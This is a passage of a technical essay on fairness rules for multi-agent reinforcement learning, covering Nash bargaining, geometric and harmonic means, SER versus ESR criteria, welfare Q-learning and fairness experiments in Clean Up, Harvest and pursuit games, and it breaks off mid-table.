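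However, normalising can make the choice depend on outcomes that are never selected. Suppose a fourth outcome, (0, 0, 50), becomes available. Its geometric and harmonic means are both zero, but it widens the range to 0–18 for the first two agents and 0–50 for the third. B becomes (0.67, 0.67, 0.04) and C becomes (0.28, 0.28, 0.1). Their harmonic means are 0.11 and 0.17, so the harmonic mean now selects C. If a designer estimates the ranges during training, the objective will shift whenever an agent discovers a new best or worst outcome. Normalising also treats every agent's best outcome as equally good, even if one agent has much more at stake.

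### Subtracting the fallback payoff

Nash's solution is to choose a separate zero for each agent. An agent's fallback payoff is what it would get if it did not cooperate. Bargaining theory calls the list of these payoffs the disagreement point. Subtracting the fallback payoff d from the score x leaves the agent's gain from cooperating, and the Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the gains:

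(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂)

The maximum is taken over outcomes in which neither agent gets less than its fallback payoff. Adding 100 to all of an agent's scores also adds 100 to its fallback payoff, so its gain stays the same. Multiplying its scores by a positive constant multiplies its gains by the same constant, which doesn't change the ranking of outcomes. The result therefore doesn't depend on the arbitrary numbers a and b in au + b.

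In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap objects but have no money. Bill starts with objects worth 12 to him, and Jack with objects worth 6 to him. The product of their gains is highest when Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gives up 8 and receives 20, a gain of 12, while Jack gives up 4 and receives 9, a gain of 5. If all of Jack's numbers are multiplied by 10, the same swap still maximizes the product. Maximizing the sum, however, would then mean giving Jack everything except perhaps the pen, which would be worth 10 to each of them, so Bill would end up with less than he had before trading.

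Nash derives the product from three conditions on a fair agreement between two equally skilled bargainers. There must be no other agreement that both would prefer. If swapping the two bargainers would leave the set of possible gains unchanged, they must gain equally. If some options are removed but the agreed one remains, the agreement must stay the same.

The proof relies on the freedom to choose units. We can choose them so that the outcome with the highest product has gains of (1, 1). No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small probability and (1, 1) the rest would have expected gains with a product above 1, the highest possible. All the options therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which no pair of gains adds up to more than 2. In that set, the first two conditions select (1, 1). Removing the extra options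 cannot change the agreement, so (1, 1) is also the solution to the original problem.

Subtracting fallback payoffs guards each agent against losing by cooperating, but it gives poor agents no extra protection. Suppose two agents divide 12 units, and their fallback payoffs are 0 and 6. Maximizing the product of their gains over these fallbacks gives them 3 and 9, while maximizing the product of their total payoffs would give them 6 each. Nakamura and Kaneko's case for letting a single zero outweigh all other gains is also much weaker after the subtraction, because a zero then means that an agent gets its fallback payoff, and an agent with good alternatives may be comfortable with that.

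Subtracting the fallback payoffs also causes a problem in training, because agents that have barely started to learn often have negative gains, for which the logarithm is undefined. The designer then needs another objective until every agent has a positive gain.

### Who sets the zero?

If agents report their own fallback payoffs, they have a reason to exaggerate them. Suppose all three agents in the example have a fallback payoff of 0, so B has the highest product. If the third agent claims 1.5, B's product falls to 12 × 12 × 0.5 = 72, while C's is 5 × 5 × 3.5 = 87.5, so C is chosen and the third agent's score rises from 2 to 5. Agents 1 and 2 can reverse this by claiming 1 each, which gives B a product of 60.5 and C a product of 56. If the third agent claims more than 5, no outcome meets its claim and there is no agreement.

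A designer could measure the fallback payoffs instead, for example by training each agent on its own reward alone. The result would depend on the learning method and on what the other agents did during training. Nash's 1950 paper avoids this difficulty by assuming that neither bargainer can affect the other without the other's consent. But in Clean Up, the game with the polluted river, an agent that stops cleaning reduces everyone's harvest. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to situations where threats matter. An agent that can lower the others' fallback payoffs can improve its own share without contributing anything, so a designer has to decide whether sabotage is a legitimate alternative to cooperation.

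### What each rule compares

The changes that leave a rule's ranking alone show which comparisons between agents it needs.

| Rule | Changes that never affect the ranking | What the scores must share |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Moving each agent's zero separately; one change of unit for all | A unit |
| Geometric mean | Changing each agent's unit separately | No common unit, but each agent needs a meaningful zero |
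| Harmonic mean | One change of unit for all | A unit and a meaningful zero |
| Minimum | Any increasing change applied equally to all | A way to tell who is worse off |

The harmonic mean has the strictest requirement. The scores must be on what Nebel (2024) calls an interpersonal ratio scale, on which it makes sense to say that one person's welfare is twice another's. Nebel considers this the strongest kind of scale that could plausibly apply to welfare.

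The geometric mean requires each agent's scores to be on a ratio scale, but the agents don't need a common unit. In an earlier paper, Nebel notes that Skyrms and Narens (2019) defend the view that welfare has this structure. Using the geometric mean still involves a moral judgment, since it treats a small percentage gain for one agent as equal to the same percentage gain for any other.

Some economists have rejected all such comparisons. Kenneth Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*). He also thought that measuring an individual's utility was irrelevant to welfare comparisons, which would rule out all three means. This position leaves only people's rankings to work with, and his impossibility theorem shows that no rule based only on rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions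 when there are at least three options. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way to avoid this result is to use richer information about well-being, including comparisons between people.

Contributors' scores can usually be compared by the work done, since a pallet counts the same whichever robot moves it. Beneficiaries' scores are harder to compare. Two passengers' delays in minutes share a unit and a zero, although a minute may matter more to one of them. Satisfaction scores that a program learns separately from each passenger's choices may share neither, in which case a designer who averages them is arbitrarily deciding how much one passenger's satisfaction counts against the other's.

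## Should the mean be taken at each step, over each episode or over long-run averages?

Each agent in the earlier examples had a single, fixed score. In training, agents collect rewards at each step, and chance makes episodes differ. To get one number, a designer must therefore combine rewards over agents, time and possible random outcomes, and choose the order in which to combine them.

The order makes no difference for the arithmetic mean, because each of the three operations is a sum or a weighted sum, and these can be done in any order. With the geometric and harmonic means, changing the order can reverse which of two options scores higher.

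Suppose one policy gives two agents rewards of either (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, while another always gives them (4, 4).

| Calculation | Coin toss | Certain (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, in either order | **5** | 4 |
| Geometric mean of the expected scores | **5** | 4 |
| Expected geometric mean of the scores | 0 | **4** |

Before the toss, each agent expects 5, and the geometric mean of (5, 5) is 5. But however the coin falls, one agent gets nothing, so the geometric mean of the actual scores is always 0. The harmonic mean is also 5 for the expected scores and 0 for the actual scores.

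Turning a list of returns into one number is called scalarisation, and the two orders take their names from it. The scalarised expected return (SER) averages each agent's return over chance and then applies the aggregation rule. The expected scalarised return (ESR) applies the rule to each episode's returns and then averages the results. With G for the list of returns in one episode, W for the rule and E for the average over chance:

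SER = W(E[G])

ESR = E[W(G)]

For power means with an exponent of 1 or less, ESR is never higher than SER. The two are equal if the agents' returns keep the same ratio in every episode, even if the total varies.

### Equal prospects or equal results

SER favours policies that give agents equal expected returns, while ESR favours policies that give them equal returns within each episode. Fan and colleagues chose ESR because they did not want to call a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode. *Fairness in Cooperative Multiagent Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of power plants that supply different parts of a city. Each neighbourhood needs electricity every day, so a good average over many days does not make up for a day without it.

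However, ESR can select a policy that lowers everyone's expected return. In another of Chouaki and colleagues' examples, one action gives (5, 2) or (3, 4) with equal probability, and a second gives (8, 0) or (1, 7). The first has expected returns of (4, 3) and the second (4.5, 3.5), so SER selects the second. ESR selects the first, because the product of the two returns averages 11 for the first action and 3.5 for the second. If the same two people face this choice hundreds of times and their returns add up, ESR will almost certainly leave both worse off than SER would.

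Under ESR, rotating an advantage between episodes also doesn't raise a policy's score. A policy that always gives (9, 1) and one that tosses a coin between (9, 1) and (1, 9) both have an expected geometric mean of 3, although the first favours the same agent every time. Under SER, the first scores 3 and the second 5. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that only the welfare of expected returns can properly guarantee fairness, because the welfare function is non-linear. The rotation example gives this claim some support, but non-linearity alone can't establish it, since non-linearity is also why SER ranks the coin toss above (4, 4).

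Under SER, agents can sometimes raise the objective by randomising their own actions, but they may need to coordinate the randomness. In a game from Chouaki and colleagues, two agents each choose a or b. The scores are (5, 5) if both choose b, (1, 1) if both choose a, and (11, 0) or (0, 11) if they differ. If the agents use a shared coin toss to choose between (11, 0) and (0, 11), their expected scores are (5.5, 5.5), with a product of 30.25, compared with 25 for (5, 5). If they randomise separately, they sometimes get (1, 1), and the highest product they can reach is about 25.5, when each chooses b 90% of the time.

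Under ESR, the product, the geometric mean and the sum of logarithms are no longer interchangeable. Suppose the choice is between a coin toss that gives both agents 6 or both agents 1, and a certain (4, 4). The expected product is 18.5 for the toss and 16 for the certain option, so maximising it selects the toss. The expected geometric mean is 3.5 for the toss and 4 for the certain option, so maximising it selects (4, 4). Both agents receive the same reward in every outcome, so the two objectives differ here only in how they treat risk. The sum of logarithms is even more risk-averse. If the toss instead gives both agents 9 or both agents 1, maximising the expected geometric mean selects the toss, by 5 to 4, but maximising the expected sum of logarithms selects (4, 4).

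The result also depends on the length of an episode. Suppose each episode contains several tosses of the original coin, and each agent's winnings add up over the episode. The expected geometric mean per toss is 0 for one toss, 2.5 for two, 3.5 for three, 4.04 for four and 4.7 for ten, because luck evens out within longer episodes. Under ESR, the certain (4, 4) per round is therefore better in episodes of up to three rounds, and the coin is better in longer ones. A designer who sets the episode length for computational convenience may also be deciding how long an agent can go without reward before it counts as unfair.

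### Taking the mean at every step

A designer can also apply the rule to the rewards at each time step and add up the results. This is convenient because ordinary training software expects one number per step. But it penalises agents for taking turns.

Suppose one agent cleans a river while the other picks 10 apples, and they swap roles at every step. After ten steps each has 50 apples. If neither cleans, each picks 3 apples per step and ends with 30. When they take turns, one agent receives nothing at each step, so the geometric mean of their rewards is always 0, compared with 3 when neither cleans. Maximizing the per-step mean therefore favors the policy that leaves both agents with fewer apples. Adding 0.1 to each reward does not change this choice, because the means are then about 1.0 and 3.1.

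Some harms depend on what happens at one moment. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) uses exposure to toxic substances as an example. A large dose can injure someone within a day, while smaller doses do harm by adding up over months. The paper recommends a per-step rule for immediate harms, ESR when a single run matters (such as one patient's treatment), and SER when a policy runs many times and only the average matters.

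They also trained programs to assign three workers to three tasks over 30 days. Their rule adds up the workers' safety scores, each of which drops steeply around a dose of 25 a day or 400 a month. The program with the daily rule mostly kept workers on the tasks that matched their skill. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker receives an average dose of about 17.5 a day, which is below the daily limit but adds up to 525 over the month. The ESR program rotated the workers and kept all three near 400 for the month, though they sometimes exceeded the daily limit. The SER program protected the two more skilled workers and, in Mertens and colleagues' word, "sacrificed" the third.

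That sacrifice is weak evidence against SER. The safety score flattens for a worker far above the limit, so further exposure barely lowers it, and concentrating the exposure on one person can raise the total. The geometric mean instead gives a badly-off worker more weight. Mertens and colleagues also used a different learning algorithm for each criterion, with only three runs of each, so the algorithms may explain some of the differences.

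### Why step-by-step planning breaks down

Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a state s in terms of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = the highest value, over actions a, of r(s, a) + γ × E[V(next state)]

The equation lets a program plan backwards from the end of an episode, one decision at a time. It doesn't include past rewards because, when the objective is a sum, they add the same amount to every option and so can't change which action is best.

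With the geometric mean, the best action can depend on the rewards the agents have already received. Suppose that in the last step a program can give 3 units to agent 1 or 2 units to agent 2. If the agents have (10, 1) so far, the products of their final totals are 13 and 30, so agent 2 should get the units. If they have (1, 10), the products are 40 and 12, so agent 1 should get them. A stationary policy, which depends only on the current state, must treat both cases alike.

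Fan and colleagues give an example in which a stationary policy does much worse than one that keeps a record of past rewards. Chance first gives 1 unit to one of n users. The program then chooses one user to leave out and gives 1 unit to everyone else. If it leaves out the user who already has a unit, everyone ends with 1. Otherwise, the user left out ends with 0, which makes the geometric mean 0. A program that keeps a record of the first step always gets a geometric mean of 1. A stationary policy has no such record, so it leaves out the right user with probability 1/n. Its expected geometric mean is therefore 1/n, which is 0.01 with 100 users.

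For ESR, a designer can restore the Bellman equation by adding every agent's running total to the state and giving a single reward, W of the totals, at the end of the episode. But this can make the number of states very large. If ten agents can each receive 0 or 1 at each of 100 steps, there are about 10²⁰ possible lists of totals.

Running totals are not enough under SER, because the value of an action depends on what the policy does in episodes that turn out differently. Giving everything to agent 1 when a coin lands heads is a good choice only if agent 2 gets everything on tails. *AETDICE* (2026), which develops a method for learning under both criteria from recorded data, gives an example with three actions whose sums of logarithms are log 9, log 16 and log 9, as they would be for scores of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). The balanced action is the best single choice, but an even mix of the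 two lopsided actions has a higher SER value, log 25. A program that evaluates actions one at a time would not find this mix.

SER is still the easier criterion to optimise if the program knows how the environment works. A policy's expected returns are a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. The possible frequencies form a convex set, so a weighted average of any two possible sets of frequencies is also possible. Maximising the sum of the logarithms of expected returns, which also maximises their product, is a standard problem over such a set and has efficient solutions. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, use this structure to compute policies that maximise the product. Such a policy may have to randomise, but its actions don't have to depend on what each agent has already received.

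### Welfare Q-learning

Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate of the future return for each state and action. Fan and colleagues' method, welfare Q-learning, keeps a separate estimate for each agent. It also tracks the total each agent has received so far in the episode. At each step, it adds each agent's total to that agent's estimate for each action, discounting both consistently, and takes the action that scores highest under the aggregation rule. This gives priority to agents that have received little so far.

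After each action, the program moves the table entry towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimates for the best action in the next state. It chooses that best action by applying the rule to the estimates alone, without the running total. The table therefore predicts what would happen if the program ignored the running total from then on, so it is only a rough guide to what the program will actually do.

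Fan and colleagues tested Welfare Q-learning on a simulated taxi that serves several routes and carries one passenger at a time. Of the four methods they compared, it had the highest average Nash welfare and the second-highest total reward. Giving each route a fixed weight produced the highest total reward but the lowest Nash welfare, because no set of weights made the taxi serve every route. The same learned table did worse than Welfare Q-learning on both measures when used without the running total. Welfare Q-learning learned more slowly as the number of routes grew.

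Fan and colleagues prove that the table settles on fixed values, but they don't guarantee that the resulting policy is optimal. Their convergence proof assumes that each update brings any two tables closer together, but this assumption seems to fail when two actions are nearly tied. If two actions in the next state have estimated returns of (9, 1) and (1, 9), a tiny change in either pair can change which one the program uses in the update.

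The method also does not match its ESR objective, because each entry in the table is an average over chance. In the opening example, the table would show (5, 5) for the coin toss, and the program would choose it over (4, 4). The program can use the running total to correct inequality that has already arisen, but it cannot see from the averages how much inequality chance has yet to produce.

### How hard is the problem?

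Fan and colleagues prove that the ESR problem of maximising expected Nash welfare is APX-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the best policy, even when the environment is fully known and nothing in it is random. The proof starts from the problem of dividing indivisible items among people, which was already known to be APX-hard, and turns it into an environment where one item comes up at each step and the action decides who gets it.

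SER avoids this difficulty because the program can hold a lottery for each item, which divides the item in expectation. The hardness result also concerns the worst case. With two agents and small whole-number scores, a program can keep a table of all the totals it might reach.

When the program must also learn how the environment works, researchers measure how fast its regret grows. The T^((N−1)/N) bound from Zhang and colleagues assumes that each action's average scores stay the same. They also show that if scores can change arbitrarily from round to round and the program receives only the scores of the action it took, no algorithm can make the average regret per round shrink to zero. Total regret of about √T is possible, however many agents there are, if the program also receives the scores that every other action would have given. In all these results, the program averages over its random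 choice of action before applying the geometric mean, as in SER.

Mandal and Gan's bounds cover environments with several states and episodes of H steps. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the algorithm is given the reward functions but not how actions change the state. For the product of n agents' expected returns, their algorithm's regret over T episodes is at most about n × H^(n+1) × S × √(AT), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. They also prove that this regret grows exponentially with n in the worst case. For the minimum and the generalised Gini rule, the upper bound is only H² × S × √(AT).

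Much of that difference comes from the objectives' different scales. The product of n returns can be as high as H^n, while the minimum cannot exceed H. Dividing each upper bound by its objective's highest possible score makes the product's bound only n times the minimum's. The exponential growth matters more when even the best policy gives each agent a small fraction of H, because the best achievable product is then far below H^n.

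*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (Wang and Xu, 2026) studies agents that learn separately and share estimates with their neighbours. Its algorithm for the product has regret of at most about T^(3/4), compared with √T for its algorithm for finding Pareto-optimal actions. Wang and Xu attribute the gap to fairness. But both figures are upper limits, so a better algorithm or a tighter proof might narrow the gap.

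### When each round is a different person

In *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022) treat each round as a new patient in a clinical trial who receives one of k drugs. They define Nash regret as the best drug's average benefit minus the geometric mean of all T patients' expected benefits. The arithmetic mean could be high despite careless testing on the first few patients, and the geometric mean penalizes such testing more.

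Their algorithm first assigns drugs at random and then increasingly favours those that work. If benefits lie between 0 and 1 and the number of patients, T, is known in advance, its Nash regret is at most about √(k log T / T), which is close to the best possible even for the arithmetic mean. If T is unknown, the bound grows by a factor of log T. Upper confidence bound, the standard algorithm for such problems, has no meaningful guarantee for Nash regret. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) extends Nash regret to other power means, and has to assume that expected benefits are never negative.

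Random assignment helps because Barman and colleagues calculate each patient's expected benefit before taking the geometric mean. Each early patient has at least a 1/k chance of getting the best drug, so their expected benefit is at least 1/k of the maximum, even if all the other drugs are useless. Patients who actually receive a useless drug therefore count as partly helped.

Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, objects that a trial happens only once, and takes the geometric mean over the drugs that patients actually receive. Ghosh's algorithm tries the drugs in rotation and achieves nearly the same bound, both on average and with high probability in a single trial, provided that every drug has an average benefit above some positive minimum. In a trial of 1,000 patients, giving one of them a drug with an average benefit of 0.001 instead of 1 lowers the geometric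 mean by only 0.7%, while a drug with no benefit lowers it to zero. Ghosh proves that without the minimum, no algorithm that might try every drug can guarantee that its regret shrinks to zero.

Even this stricter measure averages over some of the luck, because it scores each patient by the average benefit of the drug they received. A patient whose treatment fails still counts as having received that average benefit.

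## What happens when learning agents are trained on these rules?

Ghosh's guarantees cover a program that chooses among a fixed list of drugs. Much less theory exists for games in which agents move around, see only part of the map and change each other's environment. Researchers mostly train neural networks on such games and measure what happens.

### The training signal

Most of these experiments use policy gradient methods. Each agent's policy is a neural network that gives every action a probability. After a batch of episodes, training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. This difference, called the advantage, is the agent's expected return after the action minus its expected return before it. A second network, the critic, learns from experience to estimate expected returns.

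One agent's action can affect everybody's return, so it has a separate advantage for each agent. Let V_j be agent j's expected return and A_j the action's advantage for agent j. When training maximises the sum of the expected returns, their slopes add up, and the signal for the action is

A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ

When training maximises the sum of the logarithms, the chain rule changes the signal. The slope of log V is the slope of V divided by V, which gives

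A₁/V₁ + A₂/V₂ + … + Aₙ/Vₙ

Xu and colleagues, in their February 2026 paper on altruism, call this the fair advantage function. For any other exponent p, V^p / p takes the place of log V. Its slope is V^(p−1) times the slope of V, so the general signal is

A₁/V₁^(1−p) + A₂/V₂^(1−p) + … + Aₙ/Vₙ^(1−p)

Suppose two agents expect returns of 9 and 1, and an action would raise the first agent's return by 2 and lower the second's by 0.5. The signal is +1.5 under the sum and 2/3 − 0.5, or about +0.17, at p = 1/2, so training makes the action more likely in both cases. The signal is 2/9 − 0.5, or about −0.28, under the geometric mean and about −0.48 under the harmonic mean, so training makes the action less likely.

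Training with the geometric mean is also unaffected by the units of each agent's rewards. If a designer multiplies one agent's rewards by ten, its advantages and expected return both grow tenfold, so their ratio stays the same.

The V in these formulas is the expected return from the start of the episode, so the weights stay fixed until the episode ends. Unlike in welfare Q-learning, an agent that has had bad luck so far gets no extra priority. The objective is also between SER and ESR, because it averages over chance events within an episode before taking the logarithm but averages over starting positions afterwards. A policy that gives very little reward to whichever agent starts in a bad spot therefore scores poorly, even if every agent is equally likely to start there.

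Before the weighting was named, Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2021) derived the same gradient for any differentiable welfare function in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it with a generalised Gini rule and with a power mean at p = 0.1, which is close to the geometric mean.

### The Clean Up game

Both experimental papers by Xu and colleagues use Clean Up, which Edward Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2018. The agents live on a grid with an orchard and a river. Picking an apple earns an immediate reward, but cleaning the river earns nothing. As pollution builds up in the river, apples grow more slowly, and above a certain level they stop growing. An agent can't clean and pick at the same time, so each one does best if another agent does the cleaning.

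Clean Up is a useful test because a high total reward can be unevenly distributed. If everyone picks, the orchard empties and the total is low. If a few agents clean full-time while the others pick, the total can be high, but the cleaners get nothing. The group can also take turns cleaning and picking.

Xu and colleagues measure efficiency by the number of apples eaten per episode and inequality by the Gini index of the agents' apple counts. The index alone can mislead, because a group in which every agent picks only one apple gets a perfect score of 0.

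### Nash welfare against the sum

In the February experiment, Xu and colleagues trained seven agents, each with its own networks and a view limited to an 11-by-11 window around it. Agents started in random places, and the researchers limited episodes to 100 steps so that an agent starting near the orchard would be better off than one starting near the river. They used MAPPO, a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which clips each update so that the policy can't change too much at once. For the fair version, they replaced the ordinary advantage with the fair one.

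Under Nash welfare, the group's harvest rose steadily to about 120 apples per episode, and all seven agents ate similar amounts. Under the sum, the harvest levelled off near 40. Only two agents learned to pick apples, while the others cleaned the river or did nothing. The Gini index was near 0.8. It would be 0.71 if two agents split all the apples evenly and 0.86 if one took everything, so one of the two probably ate most of the harvest.

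This result is odd, because the group trained to maximise total apples got a third as many as the fair group. The rules of the game allowed it to behave as the fair group did, which would have tripled its total, so the fault lies in the learning rather than in the sum as a goal.

Xu and colleagues blame credit assignment, which is hard under the sum because each agent's signal mostly reflects the others' rewards. Suppose an idle agent expects 0.5 apples and a busy harvester expects 16. The idle agent enters the orchard and gets one apple more than expected, while the harvester, by bad luck, gets four fewer. The sum's signal is 1 − 4 = −3, which discourages the idle agent from visiting the orchard. The fair signal is 1/0.5 − 4/16 = +1.75, which encourages it. Over enough episodes the harvester's luck would average out under either rule, but with limited data the idle agent may stop visiting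 the orchard before that happens.

In their account, dividing by expected return shrinks the signal from other agents' rewards, which is true for an agent doing worse than the others, as in this example. For the harvester the effect is the opposite, because its own extra apple counts 1/16 and an idle agent's counts 2. The fair rule therefore makes learning easier for the agents that have learned least and noisier for those already doing well. This seems worthwhile in Clean Up, since five of the seven agents were stuck.

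There are several reasons to be cautious about the threefold gap. The paper doesn't state how many random seeds the researchers used for training, and the shaded bands on its learning curves show the highest and lowest values in a rolling window, not the variation between independently trained groups. The game was also easy. Xu and colleagues point out that, at the rate apples regrew, seven agents were too few to make them scarce, and they suggest testing more agents with slower regrowth. They also have no proof that the fair advantage is valid inside PPO's clipped update, and they recommend a stronger learning algorithm for the utilitarian side of the comparison.

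### When unequal roles help the team

Some tasks need specialised roles, although these were a trap in Clean Up. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021) trained three pursuers to catch an evader. A capture earned 50 points, and each step without one carried a penalty of 0.1. In one condition, only the pursuer that made the capture received the 50 points. In the other, each pursuer received the team's total.

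The researchers fixed the evader's speed at 1.0 and made the task harder by slowing the pursuers. With individual rewards, the capture rate fell quickly once the pursuers were no faster than the evader, because chasing it in a straight line no longer worked. With a shared total reward, the pursuers kept up their capture rate even at half the evader's speed. They did this by having two pursuers herd the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures.

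Grupen and colleagues propose a fix called Fair-E, which keeps the summed reward but constrains the policies. All pursuers must use identical networks, so that swapping two pursuers' positions swaps their actions. Grupen and colleagues prove that, if the agents have equal abilities and interchangeable starting positions, an observer can then learn nothing about an agent's reward from its identity. In tests, the pursuers shared the captures almost evenly. But once their speed dropped below 0.9, the capture rate fell much faster than it did without the constraint, because the constraint stopped them from taking different roles.

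A softer version, Fair-ER, adds a penalty when pursuers' actions differ. With penalty weights between 0.1 and 0.5, the team kept its capture rate until the pursuers' speed fell to 0.7, though captures were somewhat less evenly shared. A weight of 1.0 did worse than Fair-E. Fairness did not lower the capture rate when pursuers were fast, but it lowered the rate more as they slowed down. The fairness measure has the same weakness as the Gini index, since a team that never catches anything counts as perfectly fair.

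Unlike Fair-E, Nash welfare of expected returns doesn't require the pursuers to behave alike. They could keep the herding strategy and take turns making the capture, which would give all three the same expected return without lowering the capture rate. They would need some way to agree on whose turn it was, and the designer would need to deal with the negative rewards.

### How much of the others' reward should an agent learn from?

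If credit assignment is the problem, giving each agent's own reward more weight should help. Xu and colleagues varied the altruism weight w, which here multiplies the other agents' terms in each agent's signal. All versions used logarithms and kept the Gini index between about 0.05 and 0.2.

The best value was w = 0.7. Full sharing, w = 1, did worst on both the harvest and the Gini index, which surprised the researchers. The harvest also dropped at w = 0.2, which they attributed to agents being too selfish to coordinate the cleaning. They repeated the sweep with a simpler algorithm, a fair version of multi-agent advantage actor-critic. This time w = 0.5 did best, but training was very noisy, with several steep drops in the harvest.

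All agents maximise Nash welfare itself only under full sharing (w = 1), so the rule did better when agents followed it less closely. This again suggests a problem with learning rather than with the goal. But the size of the effect is hard to explain, because with seven agents on equal returns, lowering w from 1 to 0.7 only raises the weight on an agent's own term from 14% to 19% of the total. The result therefore needs repeating with several seeds before a designer relies on 0.7.

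Xu and colleagues also left out a more informative comparison, between Nash welfare and a sum with w below 1. They compared the two only at w = 1, where credit assignment is hardest. A sum with w = 0.7 might have freed some of the five stuck agents too, and the gap of 120 to 40 could then have been much smaller.

Zimmer and colleagues had dealt with the same difficulty by splitting each agent's policy in two. In their system, called SOTO (self-oriented, team-oriented), one network learns to maximise the agent's own return, and a second learns to maximise the welfare function. The second network receives the first network's suggested action and the neighbours' expected returns as inputs, so an agent that is behind can copy the selfish action and an agent that is ahead can choose a different one. Every agent uses its selfish network at the start of training, and the probability of using it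 falls steadily to zero by the halfway point.

The researchers tested SOTO on a game called Matthew Effect, in which ten Pac-Man characters of different sizes collect resources. Each one grows bigger and faster as it collects, so early leads widen. Over five runs of each method, SOTO did better on efficiency and equality than the same PPO learner trained directly on the welfare function, with both the Gini rule and the power mean at p = 0.1. Performance fell when the researchers replaced the selfish network with a random, untrained one, so the benefit came from what the selfish network had learned and not just from the extra input. Training the selfish network to completion before starting on the team network also worked, but took more data than switching gradually.

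SOTO's results fit the February sweep, since in both cases agents did better when part of their training ignored the group. But its method may not transfer to Clean Up. Each agent's critic ignores the effects of other agents' actions, and Zimmer and colleagues' convergence theorem allows for the resulting error. Those effects matter a great deal in Clean Up, because the reward for cleaning goes mostly to other agents.

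The restriction to positive scores also affected the tests of SOTO. In a simulation of nine traffic lights, each agent's reward was minus the total waiting time at its intersection, so the researchers could not use the power mean. They used only the Gini rule, as they did for a data-centre task. With that rule, SOTO achieved the lowest waiting times of the methods they compared. Agents that optimized only their own intersection's waiting time did worse than a well-chosen fixed schedule.

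### A stronger utilitarian baseline

Fair MAPPO and SOTO both put a fair signal into PPO's update, but neither comes with a proof that the update still improves the objective. Xu and colleagues say the same of AT-FAPPO, a 2024 method from Siddique, Li and Cao, and their June 2026 paper on training methods aims to supply the missing theory.

The paper builds on trust-region learning, which penalises large policy changes because estimates of how much a new policy will improve the objective are reliable only near the current policy. When several agents change at once, each agent's best change also depends on what the others do. Xu and colleagues adapt a heterogeneous-agent version in which agents update one after another in a random order, and each adjusts its learning signal for the changes that earlier agents have just made. The fair advantage splits into one term per agent, as the ordinary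 advantage does, so the existing proofs carry over with some changes.

The exact version of the method never lowers the objective, and it settles on Nash equilibria, where no agent can raise the objective by changing only its own policy. Such an equilibrium can still be poor. For example, if nobody is cleaning the river and it takes two cleaners to get pollution below the limit, one agent that starts to clean gains nothing for anybody. The practical algorithms also depart from the theory, because fair HATRPO replaces the penalty with a cap on the average change and fair HAPPO clips the update as PPO does. Both need access to the full state of the game for the proofs to apply.

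Xu and colleagues tested each algorithm at p = 0.5, 0 and −0.5. They compared the results with those of the ordinary versions, trained on the sum, and of February's Fair MAPPO with full sharing. They used 500-step episodes in two games, Clean Up and Harvest. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so a group that picks every apple gets no more.

In Harvest, every method learned to keep the orchard going until the end of the episode. The fair algorithms collected slightly more apples than their utilitarian versions and shared them more evenly, and lower exponents generally gave a lower Gini index. The exception was fair HAPPO at p = −0.5, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of tuning it. Fair MAPPO matched fair HATRPO on both measures.

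In Clean Up, lower exponents again gave more equal results, but Xu and colleagues call the efficiency gain over the sum "minimal". They make a stronger claim in the abstract, where they report that the fair algorithms did better than the baselines from a utilitarian point of view. Fair MAPPO, which has no guarantees, seemed to do better than either of the new algorithms.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 |
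|---|---|---|
| Algorithm trained on the sum | MAPPO | HATRPO and HAPPO |
| Episode length | 100 steps | 500 steps |
| Exponents tested besides the sum | 0 | 0.5, 0 and −0.5 |
| Harvest in Clean Up, fair rule against the sum | About 120 to 40 | Slightly higher |
| Inequality in Clean Up | Much lower under the fair rule | Lower, and falling with p |

The simplest explanation is that most of February's gap came from a utilitarian learner that got stuck, and that a better learner mostly closes the gap. But the episodes with the better learner were also five times as long, which gives agents more time to walk to the orchard from a bad start, so the evidence isn't clear. In both papers, the fair rules produced more equal harvests, and neither shows a moderate rule reducing the number of apples the group collected. For Clean Up, a designer has better reason to choose Nash welfare for its effect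 on equality than for its effect on the total.

Any difference in results between two exponents may be partly due to tuning, because the researchers tuned the algorithms separately. In Clean Up, fair HATRPO's cap on policy change was one-tenth as large at p = −0.5 as at the other exponents, and fair HAPPO's clipping range was twice as large at p = 0.5 as at the others.

None of the Clean Up groups appears to have finished learning. Agents can zap one another, which moves the target to a random place. Agents that share one objective have little reason to do this, except perhaps as a quick way to move each other around, but at the end of training all the groups still fired between 50 and 100 zaps per episode, compared with about 200 cleaning actions.

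### The weakest learner

Performance got much worse when Xu and colleagues set p below 0. In Clean Up, fair HAPPO at p = −0.5 had sudden large drops in its harvest. They attribute this to the weights in the fair advantage. As p falls, the terms for successful agents shrink towards zero, and the signal comes almost entirely from the agents doing worst.

Suppose six agents each have an expected return of 20 and the seventh has an expected return of either 2 or 0.5. The table gives the seventh agent's share of the total weight, leaving out the small constant ν.

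| Exponent p | Weakest agent expects 2 | Weakest agent expects 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
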